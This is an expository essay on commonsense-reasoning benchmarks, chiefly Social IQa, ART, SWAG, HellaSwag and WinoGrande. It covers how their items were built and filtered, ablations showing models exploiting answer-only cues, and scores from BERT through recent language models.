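A majority of three is also a weak filter on its own. If a question is so vague that everyone guesses, there is still a 78% chance that at least two of the three workers will pick the same option and the question will be kept with that option marked correct. With a majority of five, the chance falls to 63%. Most of the protection came from the second round, which the training items did not go through, and from the quality of the questions, since workers rarely had to guess.

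The builders also applied light adversarial filtering to the development and test sets, using a program that judged answers by their style. Filtering the training set too made no significant difference to the results, so they left it unfiltered.

The 37,588 finished items are split into 33,410 for training, 1,954 for development and 2,224 for testing. In the training set, correct answers average 3.65 tokens and incorrect ones 3.58, so an answer's length isn't much of a clue to whether it is right.

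A model could still benefit if the same situation appeared in both training and test questions. To prevent this, the builders kept all items from one ATOMIC event in the same set. ATOMIC's own split was already strict, because events that share their first two content words always go in the same set. Bosselut and colleagues checked the 1,954 development items against statements in the training part of ATOMIC and found matches for 34 (1.7%), most of which were side effects of their matching method. They also removed two development items and seven test items as spam. Nine items out of more than 4,000 hardly affect a score, but it is odd that they passed two rounds of voting.

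For the human baseline, new workers answered 900 items from the development set and 900 from the test set. They got 86.9% and 84.4% right, with a margin of error of a little over two points. An earlier draft, with samples of 400, gave 88.1% and 86.0%. Even after the builders had discarded every item without a majority, people disagreed with the key about one time in seven. Some of these disagreements were surely careless slips, but others may be faults in the key, which later researchers audited.

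### What BERT could do with parts of a question

The best model in the 2019 paper was BERT-large, the larger of two versions of BERT. After fine-tuning, it scored 66.0% on the development set and 64.5% on the test set, about 20 points below people. GPT and the smaller BERT scored at most three points lower. Sap and colleagues also trained BERT-large on smaller portions of the training set and estimated from its progress that it would need nearly a million training questions to pass 80%. This reflected a limit of BERT more than of the task, since Bosselut and colleagues list 78.1% for RoBERTa, a similar model trained more thoroughly, after fine-tuning on the existing questions.

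Sap and colleagues then ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of the input to see how much it contributes. These are the results on the development set, where guessing would give 33.3%:

| What BERT-large saw | Accuracy | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options only | 45.5% | 12.2 |
| Context and options | 52.1% | 18.8 |
| Question and options | 52.7% | 19.4 |
| Context, question and options | 66.0% | 32.7 |

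They concluded that the task requires reasoning over both the context and the question. BERT-large did use both, since removing either one lowered its accuracy by more than 13 points. It also combined them to some extent. Compared with giving the model only the answer options, adding the context raised accuracy by 6.6 points and adding the question raised it by 7.2. If these contributions were independent, the full model would reach about 59%. It reached 66.0%, so nearly seven points come from having the two together, as one would expect if the model sometimes interpreted the question in light of the context.

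But the first row makes it hard to read 66.0% as a measure of social reasoning, because BERT could get more than a third of its advantage over chance without any situation to reason about. It could have done this by recognizing the correct answer outright on 18% of the items and guessing on the rest. Or it could have ruled out one of the three options on 73% of the items, and never more than one. The first would suggest a limited number of badly made items, and the second would suggest that a weak distractor is normal. We can't tell from the overall accuracy which is closer to the truth.

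BERT-large's 45.5% score from the answer options alone also doesn't show how much the model relied on common sense and how much on annotation artifacts. It takes a little common sense to know that few people want to run around in a mess, whatever happened before. Picking "joy" because training answers are usually pleasant relies on an artifact. BERT-large could have done both. One way to separate them would be to have people answer from the options alone, because people know what others usually want but haven't studied the training questions. Sap and colleagues report no such test. The score also comes from only one model in 2019, so another model might answer more questions correctly this way.

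### Does training on Social IQa help elsewhere?

Sap and colleagues also presented Social IQa as something to learn from. They fine-tuned BERT-large on it first, and then on the training questions of another benchmark. They compared the result with a BERT-large that had skipped the first step:

| Benchmark | Without Social IQa | With Social IQa |
|---|---|---|
| COPA | 80.8% | 83.4% |
| Winograd schemas | 67.0% | 72.5% |
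| A larger, easier set of Winograd-style sentences | 79.4% | 84.0% |

These were new records at the time, and the paper describes the first step as giving models social commonsense knowledge "implicitly". The gains are small in absolute terms, with 13 more correct answers on COPA's 500 test questions and 15 more on the Winograd collection's 273. Each figure is also the best of several training runs. The averages are more convincing, since the average on COPA rose from 75.0% to over 80% and scores varied less between runs.

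COPA offered only 500 training questions, very few for a model of BERT-large's size, so practice on any large set of multiple-choice questions might have helped by making the training steadier. Sap and colleagues tested this by replacing Social IQa with SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag, which is similar in size but covers what happens next in video scenes. COPA accuracy was lower than with Social IQa, which they took as a sign that the social content mattered too.

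*What to Pre-Train on?* (2021) reports a broader comparison of many different first steps, using RoBERTa. RoBERTa scored 56.7% on COPA without a first step, not far above chance, and 66.5% on average with one. Training it first to judge whether sentences are grammatical, which involves no knowledge of causes, still raised the score to 63.6%. The everyday reasoning sets helped far more, raising it to 79.0% for ART and 77.2% for HellaSwag. So some of the benefit comes from extra training of almost any kind, but the type of task makes a large difference. It's harder to tell whether the content or the format is responsible, because ART and HellaSwag resemble COPA in both.

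This experiment shows that a model can learn something useful from the training questions, which could be true even if the test score were a poor measure of social intelligence.

### Which claims does the design support?

The Social IQa paper presents the benchmark as a measure of "social and emotional intelligence" and describes the inferences it requires as closely related to Theory of Mind, the ability to reason about other people's mental states.

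A system that does well on Social IQa can predict which motive, feeling or next step most crowdworkers would consider normal, given a sentence or two about an ordinary event. It's less clear that this ability extends beyond the kinds of inference that ATOMIC's builders chose. Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence on this in *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*, though they were trying to improve models, not to criticize the benchmark.

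Researchers turned statements from ATOMIC into practice questions by replacing the placeholders with names and using answers from other events as the wrong choices. They made a second set from ConceptNet and two other general databases. Then they trained RoBERTa on one set or the other and tested it on five benchmarks, without using any of the benchmarks' own training questions.

| Benchmark | No practice | Practice from ATOMIC | Practice from other databases |
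|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 47.3% | 63.1% | 54.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 45.0% | 64.2% | 67.9% |
| ART | 65.5% | 70.8% | 70.0% |
| PIQA | 67.6% | 72.1% | 72.0% |
| WinoGrande | 57.5% | 59.6% | 59.4% |

Practice from ATOMIC raised the Social IQa score by 8.3 points more than practice from the other databases. On ART, PIQA and WinoGrande the difference was less than one point. On CommonsenseQA, whose builders started from ConceptNet, practice from the other databases helped more. RoBERTa can't have gained by memorizing the tested events, because Ma and colleagues left those out. The ATOMIC set was more than three times as large, but this should have helped on the other benchmarks too.

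ATOMIC probably helps most on Social IQa because practice from it taught the model to answer nine particular kinds of question in the style that Social IQa uses. ATOMIC's social content is a weaker explanation, since ART is also largely about people in everyday stories, and the advantage nearly vanishes there. *Incorporating Commonsense Knowledge Graph in Pretrained Models for Social Commonsense Tasks* (2021) treats the match between ATOMIC and Social IQa as close enough to skip searching ATOMIC for relevant facts and train on the whole graph. This fits with Bosselut and colleagues' finding that the two resources share very few specific facts, because they still divide up social life in the same way.

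A more basic problem with the claim about Theory of Mind is that none of the nine dimensions is about what a person believes. Psychologists usually test Theory of Mind by telling a child a story in which someone leaves the room and another person moves an object while they are away. The child has to say that the person who left will look in the old place, although the child knows the object isn't there. Social IQa has no category for questions like this, so a model can answer its questions without separating what a character thinks from what is true.

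In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap and colleagues returned to the subject and added a second benchmark made of such stories. They also stated more carefully that a model with Theory of Mind should be able to solve both benchmarks, but that solving them doesn't imply a model has it. The same asymmetry weakens high scores as evidence of general AI. Low scores should also be interpreted carefully, since human workers have Theory of Mind and still miss about one question in seven.

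The choice of events also limits what a high score could show. McCarthy and Gunning cared about unforeseen situations, but ATOMIC's builders selected phrases because they occur often. The exact situations in the test are new to a model that has seen only the training questions, because the two sets share no events and the workers who wrote the contexts added their own details. But they are new examples of familiar things, such as spilling food, babysitting or checking into a hotel. The characters also have no past or peculiarities, so a question about what Alex will want to do next is about what most people would want.

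## How do multiple-choice questions test reasoning to the best explanation?

A Social IQa item describes a single event, while an ART item gives the beginning and end of a short story, and the test-taker chooses the more likely of two accounts of what happened in between. For example, if Jenny leaves a window slightly open and comes home to a mess, the most likely explanation is that a thief broke in. Philosophers call this kind of inference abduction. Bhagavatula and colleagues built ART to test abduction because people rely on it to follow stories and make sense of everyday situations.

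### What abduction is

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term. In his best-known description, someone notices a surprising fact, C, and realizes that C would be a matter of course if A were true. That person has reason to suspect that A is true.

An inference to the best explanation can have true premises and a false conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Tim and Harry, who ended their friendship after a terrible row. Someone now sees them jogging together, and the best explanation seems to be that they made up. But if they are former business partners who still have financial matters to discuss, that conclusion loses much of its support. In deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion, so no further fact can undo it. Induction is also fallible, but it relies only on observed frequencies, as when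 someone infers that John is rich because he lives in Chelsea and most people there are rich.

Before ART, language researchers mostly tested entailment, which is whether one sentence follows from another. *Interactive Model with Structural Loss for Language-Based Abductive Reasoning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a soccer game with several males playing, which entails that some men are playing a sport. The answer is already in the premise, whereas nothing in Jenny's story mentions a thief. Bhagavatula and colleagues retrained a program that had scored 88.9% on a three-option entailment test, and it scored only 58.8% on ART, where guessing gives 50%. Some of that drop comes from how they selected ART's items.

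Philosophers have used "abduction" in two senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, Peirce meant forming explanatory hypotheses, which scientists then test by other means. He called it the only logical operation that introduces new ideas. Most philosophers now mean inference to the best explanation, which is comparing the available explanations and accepting the best one. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, combines the two senses by treating abduction as generating candidate explanations and then selecting among them. ART tests selection with a multiple-choice task, αNLI, and generation with αNLG, which requires a model to write the explanation itself.

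### How crowdworkers wrote the explanations

The stories come from ROCStories, a large collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life. Bhagavatula and colleagues kept the first sentence of each story as the first observation and the last sentence as the second. For each story, five crowdworkers read both observations and each wrote a sentence saying what happened in between. The sentence had to be shorter than ten words, simple enough for a child, and free of unnecessary detail.

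Other workers then made these sentences implausible by changing as few words as possible. They could change at most five words according to the paper's main text, or four according to its appendix. They also had to stay on topic, so a story about doctors could mention a diagnosis but not aliens. The wrong explanations therefore closely resemble the right ones, and in the test set both average 8.5 words.

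Each story then had several plausible and several implausible explanations. For the development and test sets, the researchers ran 50 rounds of adversarial filtering against BERT to keep one hard pair per story, which left 1,532 development items and 3,059 test items. The training set kept all the explanations, on average four plausible and nine implausible per story.

Crowdworkers also judged what was wrong with the implausible explanation in each of 1,000 test items. In 32.5% of the items, it was unlikely to follow the beginning, and in 45.3% it was unlikely to lead to the ending. An item that Li and colleagues reproduce seems to be of the second kind. In it, Dotty was very grumpy, and afterwards she felt much better. Eating something bad would explain why she was grumpy, but only a chat with close friends explains why she felt better. In the remaining 22.2%, the "wrong" explanation made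 a coherent story and was just less likely than the other one.

### The probability of an explanation

Bhagavatula and colleagues express the task in terms of probability. If *O*₁ is the beginning, *O*₂ the ending and *h* a possible explanation, Bayes' rule gives:

P(*h* | *O*₁, *O*₂) = P(*O*₂ | *h*, *O*₁) × P(*h* | *O*₁) / P(*O*₂ | *O*₁)

The denominator is the same for both explanations, so the better one has the larger P(*O*₂ | *h*, *O*₁) × P(*h* | *O*₁). The first factor is how likely the ending is, given the beginning and the explanation. It is close to 1 when the explanation makes the ending a matter of course, as Peirce required. The second factor is how likely the explanation is, given only the beginning. Aliens ransacking Jenny's house would make the mess nearly certain, but the second factor would be tiny.

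A simpler version, which the paper calls a linear chain, replaces the first factor with P(*O*₂ | *h*). It considers how well the explanation fits the beginning and how well it fits the ending, but never all three together. The paper shows how this can go wrong with a story about Carl, who goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas for a recipe and leaves very frustrated. Either the cashier was rude, or the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones. The numbers below are invented for illustration:

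| | Rude cashier | No flour tortillas |
|---|---|---|
| P(*h* \| *O*₁), chance of this happening | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| P(*O*₂ \| *h*), chance that a random shopper leaves frustrated | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Product in the chain version | **0.030** | 0.005 |
| P(*O*₂ \| *h*, *O*₁), chance that Carl leaves frustrated | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Product in the full version | 0.030 | **0.045** |

In the chain version, the rude cashier is the better explanation by six to one, because most shoppers don't care whether a store has flour tortillas. But Carl came for flour tortillas, and once the calculation includes that goal, the missing tortillas become the better explanation by three to two.

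The formula ranks explanations only by how probable they are, which isn't quite the same as how good they are. "Something in the store upset Carl" is at least as probable as either option, because it's true if either of them upset him, but it explains almost nothing. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used a similar point against inference to the best explanation in general. If better explanations have to be more informative, they also have more ways of being false. Another philosopher, Peter Lipton, thought inference to the best explanation and probabilistic reasoning could work together, with people using explanatory considerations to decide how probable each hypothesis is. ART mostly avoids the problem because each wrong option is a light edit of a plausible explanation, so the two options are usually about equally specific.

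### What BERT's scores show

Bhagavatula and colleagues trained versions of BERT on only part of each item to find out which information it used. They also made a trial version of the dataset with GPT instead of BERT as the filter. The majority vote of several workers was right 91.4% of the time on ART, but people weren't tested on the trial version.

| What BERT saw | ART, filtered with BERT | Trial version, filtered with GPT |
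|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | 59.5% | 55.9% |
| Explanations and beginning | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| Explanations and ending | 66.6% | 68.1% |
| Everything, as a linear chain | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Everything together | 68.6% | 72.0% |

The paper's text attributes the best ART score, 68.9%, to the version that was given everything together, but its results table lists that score for the chain. The two versions' scores differ by less than the usual variation between training runs, so neither is clearly better on ART.

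BERT got about half of its advantage over guessing from the explanations alone. As with Social IQa, this could come from common sense about likely events, clues in the wording, or both. Any such clues weren't very obvious, because a simple program using only word length, word overlap and emotional tone scored 50.6%.

The 22.5-point gap between people and BERT depends partly on how the researchers filtered the questions, so it doesn't simply measure how far BERT had left to go in abductive reasoning. BERT scored 88% before filtering and 68.9% on the pairs that the researchers kept largely because BERT found them hard. The paper gives no human score for the unfiltered pairs, but people can't score above 100%, so the gap there was at most 12 points. When the researchers filtered with GPT instead, GPT's score fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, while BERT reached 72.0%. Filtering is still a sensible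 way to build a test that leaves room for improvement.

The filter also makes it difficult to tell whether BERT reasoned about the whole story, as the tortilla example requires. On the trial version, the BERT model given everything together beat the chain by 6.7 points. On ART the advantage vanished, probably because that same model was the filter. The procedure tended to remove pairs that model got right, including any it got right by combining the two observations, so the filtered test can't fairly compare it with other models.

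The trial version is fairer to both, but 6.7 points probably overstates the benefit of joint reasoning. The chain evidently used its information poorly, since it did worse than the version that saw only the ending, despite having more to go on. Seeing the whole story added 3.9 points over seeing only the ending. On ART, the items whose wrong explanation was also coherent show a hint of joint reasoning. The version that saw everything together scored 62.5% on those, against 58.5% for the chain, but there were only 222 of them, so the difference is about nine items.

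### Writing an explanation instead of choosing one

For ART's other task, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early text-writing model from OpenAI, to write the missing sentence rather than choose it. Crowdworkers then judged whether each sentence explained the two observations. They accepted 42.3% of GPT-2's explanations and 96.0% of those written by people.

The researchers also gave GPT-2 outside commonsense knowledge by using COMeT, a model trained on ATOMIC, to infer likely motives, reactions and effects for each observation. Supplying these inferences as numerical codes raised GPT-2's score to 44.6%, the best result in the paper, but supplying them as text lowered it to 38.3%. Information about what typically surrounds each event was evidently not enough for GPT-2 to connect the two observations.

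These results relied on human judges because automatic scoring worked badly, a problem that multiple-choice tests avoid. BLEU, a common measure, counts the word sequences a text shares with reference answers written by people. Even the human explanations scored only 8.25 out of 100 on it, since there are many good ways to explain the same story.

### Does a choice of two leave out the hard part?

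Choosing between two supplied explanations hardly tests abduction if abduction means coming up with new ideas, as it did for Peirce. In Jenny's story, a crowdworker has already thought of the thief, and BERT only has to choose between that explanation and another. This objection resembles Bar-Hillel's complaint about picking out the few facts that matter. Bhagavatula and colleagues quote Peirce's remark about new ideas in their introduction, although their main task doesn't require coming up with any.

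They acknowledge that offering only two explanations is a simplification. Any situation has an enormous number of possible explanations, and they wanted a test that a program could score easily and reliably. A more principled defense is that most philosophers now use "abduction" to mean comparing explanations, and even Peirce's description may not cover inventing them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that the explanation, A, already appears in Peirce's premise "if A were true, C would be a matter of course", so whoever reasons this way must have thought of A beforehand.

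This defense works for the comparison itself, but the format removes the need to judge whether the better explanation is good enough to accept, as people have to do in real life. Van Fraassen warned that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be only "the best of a bad lot", so Lipton required an explanation to be good enough as well as better than its rivals. In ART, at least one worker has already found one of the two options plausible, so a model never has to reject both. The people who provided the human baseline could answer "None of the above", but BERT had to choose one of the options.

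*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how much the forced choice helps. It tested eight language models on 27 datasets, using 50 items from each. On ART, the models averaged 84.5% when they had to pick exactly one explanation, but matched the answer key exactly only 75.0% of the time when they could mark more than one as correct. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a model that can mark both options has more ways to be wrong. But the drop also suggests that models often rank the right explanation higher without ruling out the other one.

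*AbductionBench* reports a much larger drop, to 38.2%, when models had to write the explanation themselves. This drop exaggerates how hard it is to generate explanations, partly because guessing scores 50% when there are two options but close to zero when the model has to write an answer. The judge, another language model, also compared each answer with the one explanation in the key, so it may have rejected good explanations that were different.

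*Wiring the 'Why'* used a more forgiving method and got nearly the opposite result. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote valid explanations for 94.0% of the ART stories in the paper's sample, and its explanations beat the human ones in 71.3% of direct comparisons. The best current models can therefore probably do both of ART's tasks well. The 94.0% is far higher than GPT-2's 44.6%, although the judges and criteria differ.

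Medical diagnosis is a better test of whether choosing an explanation is easier than generating one, because a proposed answer can be checked against the patient's actual disease. GPT-5.4 put the right disease in its top three 98.7% of the time when it ranked a given list, but only 63.0% of the time when it had to name three diseases without one. So leaving out the generation stage makes this task much easier. It may matter less on ART, where the stories are so ordinary that the obvious explanation is usually right.

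### Current models on ART

Language models now choose explanations about as well as people do. In *Abductive Computational Systems* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 86.2% on the test set without any training on ART. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 both scored 87.2% in *Wiring the 'Why'*. In *AbductionBench*, from November 2026, the four larger models scored between 88% and 94%, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest. Those scores come from only 50 items, so the margin of error is about seven points, and this isn't clear evidence that the models beat the human score of 91.4%.

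It's also unclear what a higher score would mean. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 new judgments on each of ART's development items. On 10.64% of the items, most people chose the explanation marked wrong in the answer key. A system that always chose the majority's answer would therefore score about 89%. To score much higher, it would have to match the key on items where most people disagree with it.

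Small models still have room to improve. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) tried to teach four of them abduction as a general skill, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. One version of the training rewarded only correct answers. The full version also rewarded written reasoning that accounted for the details in the observations and moved from the evidence to the explanation. The training tasks didn't include ART.

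| Model | ART before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for reasoning too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.25% | 71.75% | 72.25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.25% | 74.00% | 75.50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.25% | 73.50% | 78.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.50% | 78.75% | 80.00% |

Rewarding correct answers alone produced about two-thirds of the average gain on ART, but it didn't necessarily make the models consider more explanations. In the DeepSeek model's written reasoning across ten datasets, the score for exploring alternatives fell slightly after training on correct answers alone, from 1.22 to 1.16. With the full set of rewards, it rose to 1.53. Accuracy on ART rose in both cases, so it's a poor guide to whether a model weighs one explanation against another. The reasoning scores have a weakness too, because a language model assigned them and also supplied the rewards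 for reasoning during training.

One ART item shows the kind of reasoning that the extra rewards were meant to discourage. Brad gazes into a fountain downtown and then walks away whistling happily. The answer choices are that he made a wish on a shooting star or with a penny. A model trained only on correct answers chose the star. In its explanation, the tall buildings blocked Brad's view of the sky, so he must have seen the star reflected in the water. If this had happened, it would explain everything, including the whistling, but P(*h* | *O*₁), its probability given only the first observation, is very low.

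### Harder tests of abduction

Later tests use longer stories, stranger events, or evidence that arrives in stages. True Detective consists of long mysteries with scattered clues, and one part of MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems, asks who committed a murder. *Wiring the 'Why'* compares GPT-5.4 with published human averages on these and on two sets of short everyday items:

| Test | What the solver chooses | GPT-5.4 | People |
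|---|---|---|---|
| ART | What happened between two events | 87.2% | 91.4% |
| e-CARE | The cause or effect of an everyday event | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| True Detective | The solution to a long mystery | 42.9% | 47.0% |
| MuSR, murder cases | The murderer | 60.8% | 92.1% |

So a high score on ART doesn't mean that a model can find the best explanation in a long text. Models are quickly getting better at this, though. In *AbductionBench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 73.3% of a sample of True Detective cases, well above the human average, although the best human solvers exceed 80%.

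*AbductionBench* also includes Jev, a commercial decision system that picks an option without writing any reasoning. Jev scored 86.7% on ART, about the same as GPT-5.4, but only 36.0% on True Detective. Its method for choosing between two short explanations doesn't extend to weighing many clues.

UNcommonsense starts from a surprising fact, as Peirce did. It gives the model a situation with an unlikely outcome and requires it to write an explanation. ART's endings are rarely surprising, so a model can often succeed by choosing the most typical event, but this strategy helps less when the outcome itself is unusual. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, GPT-5.4's explanations still beat those of crowdworkers 84.0% of the time.

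Models do much worse when they have to revise an explanation, as someone should on learning that Tim and Harry were business partners. *AbductionBench* tests this with 50 of its 57 adapted cases, in which the model must name the group behind a cyberattack. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, which the model receives over four to six turns, naming a suspect after each turn. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. The final answer was correct in only about 20% of runs, so in more than half of all runs the model gave the same wrong answer throughout. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one. The models had their built-in reasoning switched off or set to a minimum, so they might revise more often in normal use. ART can't measure this weakness, because the model sees both observations from the start and answers only once.

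## Can a model pick the right answer without understanding the question?

A model can do this to some extent. On both Social IQa and ART, BERT scored well above chance when given only the answer options. Researchers had found the same weakness in entailment tests in 2018 and spent the next few years trying to build datasets without it.

### How wrong answers give themselves away

For SNLI, a large entailment dataset, crowdworkers read photo captions and wrote, for each one, a sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A model has to sort the sentences into these three types, which should require the caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple program on the workers' sentences without the captions. It used only single words and pairs of neighboring words,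 yet it classified 67.0% of the sentences correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer.

The program succeeded because the workers had found quick ways to do a repetitive job. To write something false, they often said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity, or used "nobody" or "no". Many of the photos showed dogs, so they wrote about cats. To write something true, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Sentences that might be true were longer and often gave a purpose for the activity. The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. The sample caption was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers mentioned "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

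Gururangan and colleagues found the telltale words with a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, class) = log [P(word, class) / (P(word) × P(class))]

This measure is zero when a word is as common in one class of sentence as in the others, and positive when the word is more common in that class. No single word was enough to identify many answers. "Sleeping" was one of the strongest clues, but it appeared in only 3.2% of the false sentences. The program did well by combining many small clues.

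They then split the test into easy items, which the simple program got right without the caption, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy items, 72.7% on the hard ones and 86.5% overall. The overall score therefore overstated its ability, though 72.7% is still far above chance. Deleting the easy items wouldn't fix the dataset. Removing every false sentence containing "no", for example, would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, making it a clue that a sentence isn't false.

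Replacing the crowdworkers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could also label machine-written sentences without seeing the sentences they were paired with. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI's human-written ones, which suggests that machine-written sentences share patterns of their own.

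### Adversarial filtering, step by step

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, tried to remove such clues automatically. Their dataset has 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. The context comes from one caption and the correct ending from the next, so nobody had to write a right answer to order. A program wrote the wrong endings, and adversarial filtering selected among them:

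1. For each context, a small language model writes 1,023 different endings, and the procedure starts with nine of them.
2. The procedure splits the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trains a classifier on the larger part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the smaller part, it looks for wrong endings that the classifier rates below the real one. These are the easy ones.
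4. It replaces up to two easy endings per context with others from the pool that the classifier rates higher.
5. It makes a new random split and repeats the process until the classifier stops getting worse.

The classifier combined four programs that used only stylistic features, such as length, word choice and how predictable the wording was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowdworkers then compared the real ending with five surviving machine-written ones, so that the researchers could drop gibberish and any ending better than the real one. People scored 88% on the finished test, and the best model scored under 60%.

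BERT came out a few months later and scored 86.7%. When Zellers and colleagues returned to the problem in 2019, they trained and tested BERT on damaged versions of SWAG to find out how it had done so well:

| What BERT saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with the words of each in random order | 60.4% |

BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG when it saw the full context and intact endings. Shuffling the words in the endings lowered its score by less than ten points. With the context removed as well, BERT still matched the best earlier model's score on the intact questions. Because BERT was trained separately on each version, these results show which clues SWAG contained, not which ones BERT used when it could see everything, but they still make the 86.7% score weak evidence of common sense.

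The problem came largely from the language model that wrote the wrong endings. When the researchers filtered its endings again with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. Nearly everything the model wrote was recognizably different from human writing, so the filter had few harder endings to choose from. With endings by GPT, a stronger language model, accuracy fell below 30%.

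### HellaSwag

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the endings and the larger version of BERT to filter them. Zellers and colleagues also added longer passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. BERT initially answered 70% to 90% of the WikiHow items correctly, and filtering lowered this to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. Longer endings gave GPT more chances to write something odd that BERT could detect, but they also made the questions easier for people, so the researchers settled on two sentences.

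On the video captions, the filter cut BERT's accuracy to 25.5%, but people got only 60% right because many of the remaining "wrong" endings made sense. Workers flagged realistic endings for replacement over several rounds, which raised human accuracy to 94%.

On HellaSwag, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. A BERT trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, although the two tests have the same format and share some video captions. Zellers and colleagues concluded that BERT was a "rapid surface learner" that had learned the quirks of SWAG instead of a general ability to predict what happens next.

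As with ART, choosing HellaSwag's items because BERT fails on them makes BERT look worse than it is. But BERT still beat every other model tested on HellaSwag, whereas ART was much harder for the model that filtered it than for others. An older system that had scored 59% on SWAG scored 33.3% on HellaSwag. So HellaSwag was hard for the models of 2019 in general, not just for the one used to filter it.

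Zellers and colleagues estimated that, without better algorithms or hardware, reaching human accuracy would take a billion hours of training on a single graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years. But by 2025, Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 92% on the benchmark. Zellers and colleagues had expected to respond to such success by building another dataset in the same format, with stronger models as adversaries.

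### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues couldn't use a filter to replace the answer options in WinoGrande, because each item's sentence names both. The original Winograd schemas used paired sentences to prevent shortcuts, but some pairs still allowed them. In one, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" removed. A program can answer correctly using only the fact that people talk about removing trees more often than roofs. By one count, 13.5% of the original problems had this weakness.

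Crowdworkers wrote WinoGrande's sentence pairs for 40 cents each. The two sentences in a pair had to share at least 70% of their words, and each pair had to include a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article, which made the topics much more varied. Three other workers checked each question and rejected it if most of them answered it wrong, if the answer was ambiguous, or if the words near the blank gave the answer away. They kept 53,000 of the 77,000 questions.

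The filter, AFLite, then removed whole questions:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 5,000 questions, and use it to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 very simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions.
3. Score each question by how often the classifiers that hadn't trained on it got it right.
4. Remove up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, as long as each scores at least 75%.
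5. Repeat until fewer than 500 qualify.

Filtering with AFLite left 12,282 questions. One rejected pair was about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored the blocks because he found them exciting, or dull. The pleasant word goes with the liked object and the unpleasant word with the ignored one, so a model can answer by matching positive and negative associations. No single word reveals this pattern, and a filter based on word counts like those of Gururangan and colleagues hardly helped. The researchers measured how differently the questions with each answer were distributed in RoBERTa's numerical representations. This difference fell from 2.53 to 2.42 with the word-count filter and to 0.12 with AFLite.

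RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, while people scored 94.0%. When RoBERTa saw only the words around the blank, it scored 50%, which is chance, so AFLite and the workers' checks had removed that shortcut. But RoBERTa's training set included the questions that AFLite had rejected. When it trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, it did no better than chance. Having fewer training questions can't explain this result, because RoBERTa scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions from the full set.

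This could mean that RoBERTa learned a shortcut from the rejected questions that still worked on the test, or that AFLite had removed good, clear examples of common sense along with the flawed ones, leaving too little to learn from. A filter that rejects questions a model answers easily will remove them whether the model relied on an artifact or on real knowledge.

### Hiding the question from large language models

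Those experiments trained a model on thousands of items, which let it learn the writers' habits. Large language models don't need such training, and they can also do better than guessing without the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four of them on HellaSwag and two exam-style benchmarks, ARC and MMLU. The models saw 5 to 25 solved examples, and then only the four options. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, they did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 70B got the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, which was 33 points above this baseline.

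A model could pick the right answer without understanding the question by judging each option separately, for example by treating options that contain "not" as usually wrong. To test this, Balepur and colleagues showed models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have been comparing the options. On HellaSwag, Llama 2 also did better with all four options, but two smaller models did better with single options, probably because the wrong endings looked wrong by themselves.

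A model can work out what the question was by comparing the answer options. Given the Social IQa options "mop up", "taste the food" and "run around in the mess", most people would guess that someone has spilled food and that the question is what that person will do next. Picking "mop up" then takes some common sense, even for someone who never saw the question.

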